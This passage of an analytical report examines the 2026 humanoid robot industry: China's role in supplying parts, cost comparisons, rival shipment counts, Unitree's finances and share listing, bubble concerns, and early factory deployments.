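The joint then turns at a fiftieth of the motor's speed, with almost 50 times its torque after friction losses. These reducers are compact and precise, but few companies can make them well, and McKinsey expects shortages if demand for humanoids grows quickly. The thin cup also doesn't withstand repeated impacts well, so designers of running legs often use planetary gears instead, in which several small gears circle a central one.

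Some robots also use roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. Very few companies, including Sweden's SKF, make them, and delivery takes a long time. Bearings let all these parts turn smoothly under load.

China's share of production varies a lot between parts. China Daily's *Global robot supply chains remain deeply interwoven* (2026) reports McKinsey's estimates that the country has 40 percent of the world's capacity for precision bearings, 35 percent for motors and 30 percent for power electronics, which control the current to each motor. Most of the capacity for all three is outside China. The headline of The Business Times' *Why it's nearly impossible to build a robot without China* (2026) is much more accurate for magnets than for motors.

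CIW News' *China Holds 63% of Global Humanoid Robot Supply Chain* gives a higher figure of 63 percent, which it attributes to a 2025 Morgan Stanley report. It also says China is strongest in parts for the robot's body, but puts its share there at only 45 percent, which is hard to reconcile with 63 percent overall. The bank's report was a map of companies, so the percentages may count companies rather than parts produced. McKinsey's figures for individual parts are more useful.

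### What a humanoid costs with and without Chinese parts

In the most direct comparison, Morgan Stanley analysts estimated in 2025 that the parts for the second generation of Tesla's Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. Humanoid.guide's *Morgan Stanley Sees 5 trillion USD Humanoid Market by 2050* reports the bank's broader finding that Chinese suppliers charge about a third of Western prices for many key parts. This is consistent with the Optimus estimate but doesn't independently confirm it, because both come from the same bank. Tesla has not published its own costs.

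Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* puts the cost of a complete humanoid in rich countries at about $200,000 in 2024, falling to $50,000 by 2050. In poorer countries, which may use more Chinese parts, it could fall to $15,000. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that the parts for a humanoid built mostly from Chinese components would cost about $35,000.

Unitree's accounts are better evidence than these estimates because they record what a company spent. Unitree reported in its May 2026 share prospectus that the 5,215 humanoids it sold in 2025 cost 319.6 million yuan to make. That is about 61,000 yuan (less than $9,000) each, down from 80,000 yuan in 2024. Its main model, the G1, is only about 1.3 metres tall, so this average can't be fairly compared with the cost of Optimus, which is the size of an adult.

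| Robot | Method | With Chinese parts | With few or no Chinese parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Optimus, second generation (2025) | Outside estimate of parts cost | $46,000 | $131,000 |
| Unspecified humanoid (2025) | Outside estimate of parts cost | $35,000 | No estimate |
| Unitree's humanoids (2025) | Company accounts, including labour and factory overheads | Under $9,000 | No estimate |
| Unspecified humanoid (2050) | Forecast for the complete robot | $15,000 | $50,000 |

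McKinsey puts the cost of parts for a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000, without separating Chinese from foreign suppliers. Even the low end is more than three times what Unitree spends on a finished robot.

Materials made up 82 percent of Unitree's costs across all its products in 2025, factory overheads 10 percent and labour 8 percent. If avoiding Chinese parts raised Unitree's material costs by the same ratio as Optimus's, its robots would cost about two and a half times as much to build.

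Moving only the factory would cost less than moving the suppliers too. The entrepreneur Chen (2026) estimates in *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever* that American wages would raise Unitree's costs by about half. The estimate assumes the same parts at the same prices and the same amount of manual work. An American factory would have a strong reason to automate, so the real increase could be smaller.

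Unitree has automated very little. When Chen visited its factory in Hangzhou in November 2026, one or two new automated lines were making motors, but workers at older winding machines filled the rest of the floor. At the end of 2025, the company's machinery was worth about $1.7 million, or roughly $50 for each robot it made that year. Unitree expects a new production line to cut the labour in each motor by 57 percent but the total cost of one robot model by only 1.7 percent. A foreign rival could easily afford such a factory, but would struggle to match Unitree's supply of cheap parts.

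Cheap suppliers only partly explain Unitree's low costs. The company designs and assembles its own motors and joints, and its humanoids share some parts with its robot dogs, which sell in much larger numbers. According to *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (Zheng, 2026), founder Wang Xingxing told investors that making core parts in-house lowers costs and speeds up redesign, and that high volumes help the company bargain with suppliers. Other Chinese robot makers can use the same industrial base, yet in 2025 Unitree kept 60 percent of its revenue after production costs, compared with 38 percent at UBTech. The companies sell different products, which explains part of the gap.

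The headline "Robot supply strategies split between US in-house tech and Chinese local ecosystem" (Shen, 2026) contrasts American companies that develop their own technology with Chinese companies that rely on local suppliers. But Unitree does both, and McKinsey finds that many humanoid makers build their own actuators only because no supplier sells what they need.

### Cars, phones and drones

China's electric-car industry gives its humanoid makers their biggest advantage in parts. Electric cars and humanoids both need strong magnets, compact motors, precision bearings, batteries and electronics that switch large currents. A supplier that already makes these for cars has the machinery and trained staff to make them for robots, and can spread the cost of its factories over far more parts than humanoid makers alone would buy.

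Some car suppliers have already moved into robots. China Daily names the established car suppliers Sanhua, Joyson and Tuopu as possible sources of parts for Optimus. Joyson and Tuopu are based in Ningbo, a port city south of Shanghai. 36Kr's *马斯克要造百万台机器人，经济学人说关键在宁波* (2026) reported in June that The Economist saw the city as the key to producing humanoids in large numbers. Morgan Stanley expects the humanoid industry to grow much as the electric car industry did, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026).

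China's car industry helps much more with a humanoid's legs than with its hands. Cars do not need fingertips that can feel a glass slipping, so car factories offer little help with touch sensors. McKinsey finds the same problem with sensors that measure force in six directions at a wrist or ankle. Makers must calibrate each one carefully, and only a few specialised companies do this.

The phone and drone industries also contribute. Phones and humanoids both need small cameras and a sensor that measures tilt and acceleration. Phone makers also know how to remove heat from a tight space, and Honor used that knowledge in its running robot. Drones, like humanoids, need light motors, fast motor control and batteries that deliver a lot of power for their weight. China's DJI is the world's largest maker of consumer drones, and Wang worked there briefly before founding Unitree.

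Suppliers in these industries often have factories close to one another. McKinsey points to clusters in Hangzhou, Ningbo, Suzhou and Shenzhen, where a robot company can find motors, circuit boards, gears, sensors and batteries nearby. Brad Porter, who runs the California robot company Cobot, said a company in China can get a part immediately but might wait days in the United States, according to *供应链绕不开中国 纽约时报：美国想自己造人形机器人，现实很骨感* (2026), Ifeng Tech's summary of a New York Times report.

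A few days' difference in parts delivery matters because engineers improve a robot by repeatedly testing it and changing the parts that fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of testing and redesign takes seven days, and the new part then takes one day to arrive in China and seven in the United States. The Chinese team could complete about 45 rounds in a year and the American team 26. The advantage would be smaller for a custom reducer that takes a supplier weeks to make in either country.

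### What Chinese makers still buy abroad

Imports make up about 20 percent of Unitree's purchases. The company does not say exactly what it imports, so in April 2026 Kharon, an American firm that researches sanctions and supply-chain risks, examined the distributors named in Unitree's prospectus. One supplies computer modules from an unnamed international brand, and the only such brand in its online listings is Nvidia's Jetson. Another distributes Intel RealSense cameras, and a third sells power chips from American and European companies. This evidence is indirect, but Nvidia has confirmed that Unitree was an early user of its latest robot computer, Jetson Thor.

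Sunny Cheung, who studies China's robot industry at the Jamestown Foundation, thinks the 20 percent figure understates the dependence. He told Kharon that Unitree's important suppliers include Japanese and German companies missing from the prospectus. A part made in China may also be made on a Japanese or German machine tool. Cheung called it "frankly delusional" to judge independence by country of origin alone. His point about machine tools is good, but a company can keep using a machine for years after its maker stops selling to China, while each new robot needs another computer.

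Unitree warned investors that export controls could disrupt its supply of imported parts, according to DealStreetAsia's *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO*.

Domestic substitutes exist for most of these parts, but some are much closer to the foreign originals than others:

- **Reducers.** Leaderdrive competes with Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco, and McKinsey lists it among the main makers, though still as an emerging one.
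- **Motors and 3D sensors.** Unitree makes its own motors, joints and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.
- **Computers.** D-Robotics, which grew out of the Chinese car-chip company Horizon Robotics, sells a robot computer rated at up to 128 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's older Jetson AGX Orin manages up to 275 trillion, and Thor is several times faster again.

Nvidia is hard to replace partly because of its software. Wang Tianmiao, a robotics professor at Beihang University in Beijing, told China Daily that Unitree does not need to recreate Nvidia's chips, simulation tools, AI models and community of developers. A company that switched to another chip would have to adapt or replace much of the software.

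Chinese robot makers also depend on foreign technology. In June 2026 Nvidia presented a standard humanoid for researchers that combines its own computer and AI models with a body from Unitree. Nvidia could use another company's body, and Unitree could use a slower computer, but each would probably end up with a worse or more expensive robot.

### Efforts to build without Chinese parts

Teddy Haggerty, Unitree's main distributor in North America since 2022, has founded Robo Inc to make humanoids near New York. He plans to make some parts and buy others from around the world, but considers a robot with no Chinese parts unrealistic. He said companies that try to exclude them end up with a more expensive product. Haggerty makes money selling Chinese robots, so he is not neutral, but his view fits Morgan Stanley's estimate for Optimus.

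Tesla, which has far more money, is still considering suppliers in both Taiwan and China. Taiwanese suppliers are preparing to provide reducers and complete joints for Optimus, according to *Tesla's Optimus Humanoid Robot Mass Production Nears As Taiwanese Suppliers Gear Up* (Zafar, 2026). Three months later, *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) described the company building robot factories in Texas and California while auditing suppliers in China. Tesla plans for the Texas factory to eventually have the capacity to make 10 million robots a year. If it ever came close to that number, even a modest saving on each actuator would be worth billions of dollars.

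Japan is strong in precision parts. Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco make reducers, and THK makes the guides that keep moving parts on a straight path. Japan's humanoid makers are weaker. At the Humanoids Summit in Tokyo, Japanese companies discussed how to compete with cheaper Chinese robots, according to China Money Network's *China's Dominance in the Robotics Industry and the Rise of Humanoid Robots* (2026).

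South Korea can draw on its own car and battery industries. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, announced in January 2026 that its parts affiliate Hyundai Mobis would supply actuators for the new electric Atlas. Chinese humanoid makers have a similar arrangement with electric-car suppliers, though Hyundai's is within one corporate group.

In Europe, Bosch is working with the German robot maker Neura Robotics on parts and motors. McKinsey describes a large car-parts company that signed three agreements within five months to develop humanoid actuators. Its partners are Neura, the British company Humanoid and the Chinese robot maker Leju. Bosch's investment arm also has a joint venture with the Chinese company Galbot. European suppliers are therefore helping to create an alternative to Chinese parts while strengthening some of the Chinese companies that compete with European robot makers.

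Magnets remain the hardest part to source outside China. A Korean or German motor may well contain Chinese magnets. Japan has experienced magnet makers, and new factories have opened in Texas and Estonia, but China does 90 percent of the processing, which leaves little capacity elsewhere. This dependence can already delay a foreign robot. Elon Musk has said that a magnet shortage affected production of Optimus.

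### Does the supply chain explain the sprint?

A sprinting robot relies most on parts that China's car industry makes well: strong motors, good magnets, a battery that delivers power quickly and electronics that handle large currents. It has little use for delicate hands or touch sensors, which suppliers everywhere make less well.

It also needs very little computing power. Huang and colleagues' running program, for example, uses its 470,000 numbers 50 times a second. At roughly one multiplication and one addition for each number, that comes to:

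470,000 × 2 × 50 = 47 million operations a second

D-Robotics' computer can perform more than two million times as many. A sprinting robot must also find its position on the track, which takes more computing, but it does not need a large AI model to choose what to do next. China's dependence on Nvidia's onboard computers would therefore barely slow a sprinter, even if it held back a robot that has to tidy a room. Training that program required only a few consumer graphics cards from Nvidia.

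Low prices matter much less for a record than for a product. If Tiangong Ultra's parts cost what Morgan Stanley estimates for Optimus, buying them outside China would have added about $85,000 to each robot. For ten robots, that would be $850,000, less than 1 percent of X-Humanoid's $100 million funding round. A well-funded American company could also afford that.

Quick access to parts is a better explanation. Guo's robots broke in testing, and a team that waits a week for each new leg cannot train nearly as much on a real machine. X-Humanoid is surrounded by Yizhuang's carmakers and robot companies, so it could probably find parts nearby. But it is unclear who made Tiangong Ultra's motors and reducers, or how long X-Humanoid waited for them. The gains during the Games came mainly from new programs and adjustments, so faster deliveries more likely helped during the year of development before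 the Games.

The supply chain also cannot explain why Tiangong Ultra beat Lightning, because Honor had access to the same industrial base. It could help explain why no foreign humanoid has come close to either robot's time. Foreign companies can buy many Chinese parts too, but they cannot easily find a nearby supplier who will change a part and deliver it the same week.

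## How many humanoids do Chinese companies sell, and does their rivalry help?

Chinese companies sell nearly all of the world's humanoid robots. They probably shipped between 18,000 and 24,000 in the first half of 2026, mostly to buyers in China, who wanted them mainly for shows, research and collecting training data. Competition has lowered the price of small humanoids and probably helped make sprinting robots faster, but the companies with the fastest robots are not the ones that sell the most.

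### Five counts of the same six months

Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted over 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, a widely quoted figure. Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted about 19,100, more than 97 percent of them from Chinese makers, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. A third, IDC, counted nearly 25,000 and put China's share at 77.9 percent, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

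Two Chinese industry bodies reported much higher totals. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance counted over 30,000 humanoids from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 counted over 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

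| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 worldwide | Over 97% |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 worldwide | At least 86% |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide | 77.9% |
| Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 from China | Almost all |
| Committee of 100 | Over 40,000 from China | 97% |

The 40,000 figure is hard to believe. Counterpoint credits AgiBot with 9,700 robots and Unitree with just over 7,000, which would leave about 23,000 for all other companies. The third-largest maker, Beijing's Galbot, shipped about 1,100, so the rest would have to come from the equivalent of 21 Galbots. AgiBot's production also fits the lower counts. It finished its 15,000th robot on 28 June, according to Sputnik's *China Takes 97% of H1 Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), and had shipped about 5,200 in 2025, which leaves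 a little under 10,000 for the first half of 2026.

IDC's 77.9 percent is probably the share of humanoids delivered in China, whoever made them, and so not comparable with the 97 percent figure. If it were Chinese makers' share, foreign companies would have shipped about 5,500 humanoids in six months. The consulting firm Omdia credits Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla with only 150 to 500 each for the whole of 2025, according to CGTN (2026). IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) also puts Chinese makers' share for 2025 at 95 percent. Smart Analytics Global estimates that over 85 percent of humanoids were delivered in China.

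A Chinese share of "over 90 percent" often appears beside Counterpoint's total, as in Le Fil Robotique's *À quelle distance sont les humanoïdes chinois d'un véritable « moment ChatGPT » ?* (2026), a French summary of press coverage of an article from Chatham House, a British think tank. Counterpoint's announcement gives only the combined share of the five largest makers, all Chinese, which shipped 86 percent of the total. Smaller Chinese companies would easily bring the Chinese share above 90 percent.

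Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Third-quarter shipments were about 45 percent higher than the quarterly average for the first half. Counterpoint's August forecast of over 50,000 for the year now looks cautious, since 12,000 in the last quarter would reach it. Morgan Stanley has also been too cautious, raising its forecast for shipments from China from 14,000 at the start of the year to 28,000 and later to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026).

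AgiBot, by contrast, overestimated its shipments. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that the company expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. By Counterpoint's count, it had shipped about 14,300 by the end of September. To reach 40,000, it would have to ship about 25,700 more in three months, which is more than IDC counted worldwide in six months.

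### What counts as a humanoid, and as a sale

These totals include some robots with wheels instead of legs. IDC counts wheeled humanoids as a separate category of its humanoid market and expects that category to grow fastest, by about 120 percent a year. Galbot, third in Counterpoint's ranking, makes a two-armed wheeled robot for carrying heavy loads in factories. Wheels suit flat factory floors, but a country could lead in wheeled robots without knowing how to build a robot that runs.

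Whether a count includes smaller robots matters even more. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids that AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). Unitree's best-selling humanoid, the G1, is also well below adult height. A research firm that left out robots shorter than an adult would report a far smaller market and probably rank the companies differently.

Counts differ even for one company in one year. Omdia credits Unitree with 4,200 humanoids in 2025, according to TechNode (2026). Unitree's prospectus records 5,215 sales, while Xinhua reports over 5,500 shipments. A robot shipped in December may be recorded as a sale in January, which could explain why shipments exceed sales, but not why Omdia's figure is lower than both. Orders are an even less precise measure, because a customer can cancel or take delivery over several years.

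Each company's market share also depends on which total is used. AgiBot's 2025 shipments, a little over 5,000 on every count, are 39 percent of Omdia's world total of 13,000 but 29 percent of IDC's 18,000. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that Counterpoint put AgiBot's share at about 31 percent of 16,000 robots, which Counterpoint described as installations rather than shipments.

For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global's figures are lower than Counterpoint's by about 13 percent for AgiBot, 16 percent for Unitree and 13 percent overall. Because the gaps are similar, this looks more like a difference in definitions or cut-off dates than a mistake about one company. Forbes points out that the two firms rank the same five makers in the same order: AgiBot, Unitree, Galbot, UBTech and Leju.

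All of these counts may miss robots that a company builds for itself. Tesla, for example, could use an Optimus in its own factory without shipping it to a customer. American output could therefore be somewhat higher than the shipment figures, though it would have to be many times higher to change the ranking.

### Who buys them

Counterpoint's breakdown by use shows where the robots went in the first half of 2026. Le Fil Robotique gives the separate shares for the first two rows, and Counterpoint confirms that they total more than 60 percent. The robot counts are based on an assumed total of 22,000.

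| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and demonstrations | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data collection and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Service and guiding visitors | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Many of the robots used for entertainment are rented. AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for performances, so the buyer is often a rental firm rather than the shopping centre where the robot dances. Unitree depends more on universities and research laboratories. Only about 9 percent of its revenue comes from industrial customers, according to Le Fil Robotique.

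The Economist estimates that up to 70 percent of the humanoids made in China in the same period may have gone to training centres, well above the 27 percent for data and research. The categories overlap, which may explain part of the gap. Counterpoint notes that shops such as unmanned pharmacies have become important places to collect training data, so a robot that fetches medicine can count as a service robot and still produce data for its maker. Even so, the two estimates are hard to reconcile completely, and the true share of robots that mainly produce data could be well above 27 percent.

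The mix of uses is slowly changing. IDC found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up over 85 percent of deployments in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, robots that serve the public in parks, shops and transport accounted for most of the growth. AgiBot may have nearly 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks by the end of the year, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Counterpoint's Ethan Qi still describes most factory and warehouse projects as experiments.

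China's sales lead extends beyond dancing robots to humanoids shipped for industrial use. Factories and warehouses took about 4,000 humanoids in the first half. If foreign makers supplied 3 percent of the world total, as Smart Analytics Global found, they shipped about 660 robots. Even if all of those went to factories and warehouses, Chinese companies would have supplied the other 3,300 or so, more than four fifths. These shipment figures don't measure how much work the robots do.

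China's lead extends to foreign customers. If Chinese customers bought only Chinese robots, Smart Analytics Global's figures imply that Chinese makers sold about 12 percent of the world's humanoids abroad (their 97 percent share of sales minus the 85 percent bought by Chinese customers). Foreign customers bought about 15 percent, so roughly four fifths of their robots came from China. That was only about 2,300 machines in six months, and a single large foreign order could change the proportion considerably. AgiBot wants overseas sales to exceed 30 percent of its total in 2026.

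The counts show that Chinese companies can build humanoids in quantity and sell them at home and abroad. They don't measure whether the buyers benefited. A rental firm can earn back the purchase price while the robots are still a novelty, and a university may never need to earn it back. Some of the demand also comes from the state.

### Over 140 makers, but five sell most of the robots

Xinhua counts more than 140 humanoid makers in China. By Counterpoint's figures, the companies outside the top five shipped about 3,100 robots in the first half of 2026. Even if Chinese companies made all of those, the other 135 or so Chinese makers would have averaged only 23 robots each.

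There is therefore less competition for customers than the number of makers suggests. AgiBot and Unitree alone shipped about three quarters of the world's humanoids in the first half of the year. A company that sells 23 robots can still test a new idea or hire away an engineer, but it cannot do much to push down Unitree's prices.

AgiBot's lead is not secure, however. By Counterpoint's figures, its share rose from about 31 percent in 2025 to 43 percent in the first half of 2026, then fell to 28.8 percent in the third quarter. Its shipments fell only slightly, from an average of 4,850 in the previous two quarters to about 4,600, but the market grew. Unitree's share also fell, from 31 to 26.1 percent, although it shipped more robots.

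UBTech's market share rose the most, from 4.4 to 19.8 percent. It sold about 970 robots in the first half of the year and about 3,200 in a single quarter after that. Compared with an average quarter in the first half, this increase made up more than half of the market's growth. Infox.ru links the rise to new lifelike robots designed to interact with visitors. UBTech may not keep the gain, since one or two large orders can raise a single quarter's sales. But the market is still open to challengers if the fourth-largest company can more than quadruple its share so quickly.

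### Have prices fallen?

The cheapest humanoids now cost a tiny fraction of what they did in 2023, but they have also shrunk.

| Robot | Launched | Height | Starting price (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1 | 2023 | About 1.8 metres | 650,000 |
| Unitree G1 | 2024 | About 1.3 metres | 99,000 |
| Unitree R1 | 2025 | About 1.2 metres | 39,900 |
| Noetix Bumi | 2025 | About 0.9 metres | 9,998 |

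Bumi costs about as much as a good phone and is the size of a small child. It competes with toys and teaching kits and could not lift a box in a warehouse. Its price shows what Chinese companies can do with cheap small actuators, but it is a poor guide to the cost of a robot that can do factory work.

Average prices have not clearly fallen. IDC's figures for 2025 are $440 million from 18,000 robots, or about $24,400 each. Smart Analytics Global expects revenue of $1.6 billion from nearly 60,000 robots in 2026, or about $26,700 each. The two firms count differently, so the rise may not be real. A single company's figures allow a better comparison. AgiBot's revenue was 1.05 billion yuan in 2025 and nearly 2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That works out to about 200,000 yuan per robot shipped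 in both periods. However, some of the revenue comes from services and software, and a shift towards larger models could hide price cuts on individual models.

Unitree also had plenty of room to cut prices. It spent about 61,000 yuan on making each humanoid in 2025 and kept 60 percent of its revenue after production costs. If that margin applied equally to its humanoids, the average selling price was:

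61,000 / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 152,500 yuan

A company caught in a severe price war does not usually charge two and a half times what its product costs to make.

The broker Guotai Securities estimates that an industrial humanoid costing about 160,000 yuan, including maintenance, would pay for itself in two years if it fully replaced a worker who earns 80,000 yuan a year. Unitree's average price is already close to that, though most of its humanoids are too small for factory work. A robot that did only half the worker's job would take four years to pay for itself at the same price, so better software could help sales as much as another round of price cuts.

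### The track and the market have different leaders

The races are the best evidence that rivalry speeds up engineering. More than 100 teams competed in the 2026 half-marathon, and Honor won in less than a third of X-Humanoid's winning time a year earlier. IDC credits the 2026 robots with improvements in liquid cooling, weight and batteries that handlers can swap without switching the robot off. X-Humanoid then beat Honor in the 100 metres. Over the four days in Beijing, Honor's robot, Lightning, improved by 0.64 seconds, nearly as much as X-Humanoid's Tiangong Ultra.

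Rivalry seems to have encouraged both teams to take risks, though they might have improved just as much by chasing Bolt's time separately. Honor lengthened its robot's legs for the Games, and X-Humanoid used newer running programs that it had not fully tested. A team that is winning comfortably has less reason to take such risks. The results were also public and easy to compare, so a trailing team knew within seconds how far behind it was.

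Success on the track has so far had little to do with sales.

| Company | Best reported 100-metre time at the 2026 Games | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X-Humanoid | 8.64 seconds | Not disclosed; outside the top five |
| Honor | 8.83 seconds | Outside the top five |
| Unitree | 12.41 seconds | Over 7,000 |
| AgiBot | None reported | About 9,700 |

The two fastest companies each shipped fewer than the 650 humanoids that put Leju in fifth place. Only Unitree is prominent in both sprinting and sales, and its sprinter was more than three seconds slower than the winner. The rivalry behind the 8.64-second run is therefore largely separate from the competition for sales. Better motors and joints could spread between the two groups of companies, since engineers change jobs and suppliers serve several companies. But buyers cannot compare how much useful work each humanoid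 does as easily as spectators can compare sprint times, so competition for customers may reward good demonstrations instead.

### Unitree's listing and accounts

On 19 August, a week before the final, Unitree became the first humanoid maker to list on a mainland Chinese stock exchange. It sold shares at 150.80 yuan, and only about one in 5,500 online applications succeeded. The sale was expected to raise 6.1 billion yuan. Caixin reported a lower figure of 4.2 billion, which was probably the company's original target. Trading opened at 1,100 yuan, 629 percent above the offer price. By 15 October the shares had fallen as low as 404 yuan, and two weeks later they traded at 666, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026).

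Unitree has substantial and growing sales, unlike many robot companies. Its revenue was nearly 1.7 billion yuan in 2025, and rose 56 percent to 1.82 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. Global Times reports that net profit rose 271 percent over the same nine months, but Yicai Global reports that it fell 19 percent to 349 million yuan when one-off gains and losses are excluded. The adjusted figure is a better measure of how the business is doing.

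Higher research spending caused some of the fall. Unitree spent 263 million yuan on research in the nine months, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and much of the increase went on AI models and computing. It has also set aside 2 billion yuan from the share sale for AI models, which is sensible because it already makes good hardware cheaply.

But research does not explain all of the fall in profit. Revenue rose by about 650 million yuan. If Unitree had still kept 60 percent of that after production costs, it would have had an extra 390 million yuan, against an extra 173 million of research spending. Profit before one-off items should then have risen by over 200 million yuan, before other costs and tax, but it fell by about 82 million. Lower prices, marketing, staff and more expensive materials may each account for part of the difference. Unitree repeatedly warned in its prospectus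 that competition was getting fiercer.

### Is it a bubble?

In late October Unitree's shares cost 465 times its annual earnings per share, compared with an average of 38.5 for makers of general machinery. To reach that average at the same share price, Unitree's profit would have to grow twelvefold, which would take a little over three and a half years if it doubled every year. Such growth is possible in a market that roughly tripled in 2026, but not while profit from Unitree's ordinary business is falling.

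Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, warned as the shares soared that the industry's "ChatGPT moment" had not yet come, according to Hindustan Times' *Robot week in China* (2026). A common definition of that moment is the point when a robot can enter an unfamiliar place and complete about 80 percent of the tasks people ask of it, without special programming. Unitree also told investors that slow commercial progress could bring the share price down. Before the listing, Lohr and Wu had described humanoids in The Star's *China's robots know kung fu and can scale walls* (2026) as impressive but yet to prove viable.

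Xinhua reports that 46 robotics-related companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, told Xinhua that Unitree's listing would move the industry from "narrative-driven hype" to a test of commercial value. If Unitree's shares fall sharply, weaker companies will find it harder to raise money.

China's state planner warned of a humanoid bubble in November 2025. Its spokesperson, Li Chao, said the country had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries, and warned that a flood of very similar robots could leave less room for research. Chinese companies now offer more than 400 models, according to Sputnik. Most of these can only have sold in very small numbers, so their makers have little hope of matching Unitree's costs.

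The usual defence of having so many companies is that nobody knows yet which design will work, so it is useful to try many. This argument is strong when the companies are trying different things. Galbot's pharmacy robots, UBTech's factory robots and Honor's running robots test different ideas about what a humanoid is for. The argument is much weaker for the fiftieth company building a small dancing robot, because the industry learns almost nothing from another one. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that consolidation had already begun.

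A bubble could also do some good, because investors who overpay for Unitree's shares today are financing research that the company might not otherwise afford, and that research will still exist if the shares collapse. The risk is greater for companies that have to wait for the breakthrough without Unitree's sales. If all 140 makers matched Unitree's current research spending of about 350 million yuan a year, they would spend 49 billion yuan a year in total, more than four times what Smart Analytics Global expects the whole world to spend on humanoids in 2026. Even by Wang Xingxing's most hopeful estimate, the breakthrough is years away, and most of these companies would need support from investors or local governments until then.

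## Can the robots do useful work, and who leads in their software?

Humanoids can do some simple, repetitive jobs, but most work more slowly than people. Few companies publish enough to show whether the robots earn back their cost. China probably has more humanoids at work than the United States. Neither country has a proven lead in the software that controls the robots, because their best models have not been run on the same tests.

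X-Humanoid's Tianyi 2.0 robot has lifted boxes weighing 8 to 12 kilograms onto shelves at the Foton Cummins engine factory in Beijing. Baptista reports that the factory described this as early-stage exploration, but gives no speed, failure rate or number of robots. Guo expects developing the AI for complex tasks to take longer than making the body reliable enough for everyday use. He thinks Tiangong Ultra could eventually do outdoor inspections or emergency rescue.

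### Why shelving boxes is harder than sprinting

A sprinting robot runs on the same flat floor at every step, while a robot that shelves boxes may find one box at an odd angle and the next much heavier on one side. Chen and colleagues report that a robot can do a task correctly at the workstation where it trained and then fail when the lighting, surface or object changes.

Much of the difficulty comes at the moment of contact. Jia Baoxiong, a research scientist at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, said the problem has moved from the last 10 centimetres to the last centimetre, or even millimetre. Cameras can guide a hand close to a screw, but the fingers then often block the view, so the robot has to feel how hard it is pressing and whether the screw is slipping. Cloth, cables and slipping objects are also much harder to simulate than a foot on a hard floor.

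Longer jobs give a robot more chances to fail. If every step has the same chance of success and the robot cannot correct its mistakes, then:

chance of finishing = (chance of success at each step)^(number of steps)

A robot that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would finish a 50-step job only 61 percent of the time. If it could also notice and fix nine out of ten mistakes, it would finish 95 percent of the time. Learning to recover from mistakes can therefore help as much as making far fewer of them.

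Safety near people is another problem. A factory arm can freeze when someone comes too close, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. Agility designed its newest robot, Digit 5, to put down its load and squat when it detects a safety problem it cannot interpret, according to Black (2026) in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*.

### Chinese robots in factories and pharmacies

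One of the more detailed Chinese examples is a factory in Nanchang, where eight AgiBot G2 robots work alongside people, testing the sound, multimedia and Wi-Fi on tablets. In *China's embodied intelligence is moving from stage to factory floor*, Chi (2026) reports that project managers put the robots at 80 to 90 percent of human efficiency. The robots have logged more than 3,000 hours, though Chi does not say whether that is the total for all eight. If it is, each has averaged about 47 eight-hour shifts.

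Another trial gives better evidence about errors. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without a mistake. It names the maker as PIABOT, possibly a garbled form of AgiBot. If one robot did all the tasks, it finished one every 12.6 seconds on average. When a robot makes no errors in n independent attempts, its true error rate is probably (with about 95 percent confidence) below 3/n, which here is 0.13 percent. That is an excellent result for one shift, but it cannot show what happens when a gripper wears out or a supplier changes a part.

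Galbot claims a much larger deployment, with more than 1,000 robots in the factories of companies such as Bosch, Toyota and the Chinese carmaker SAIC. Chi reports that its S1 robot moves heavy crates between stages of production at the battery maker CATL. Galbot shipped only about 1,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, so the claim is plausible only if most of its robots go to factories or the total includes robots shipped in other periods.

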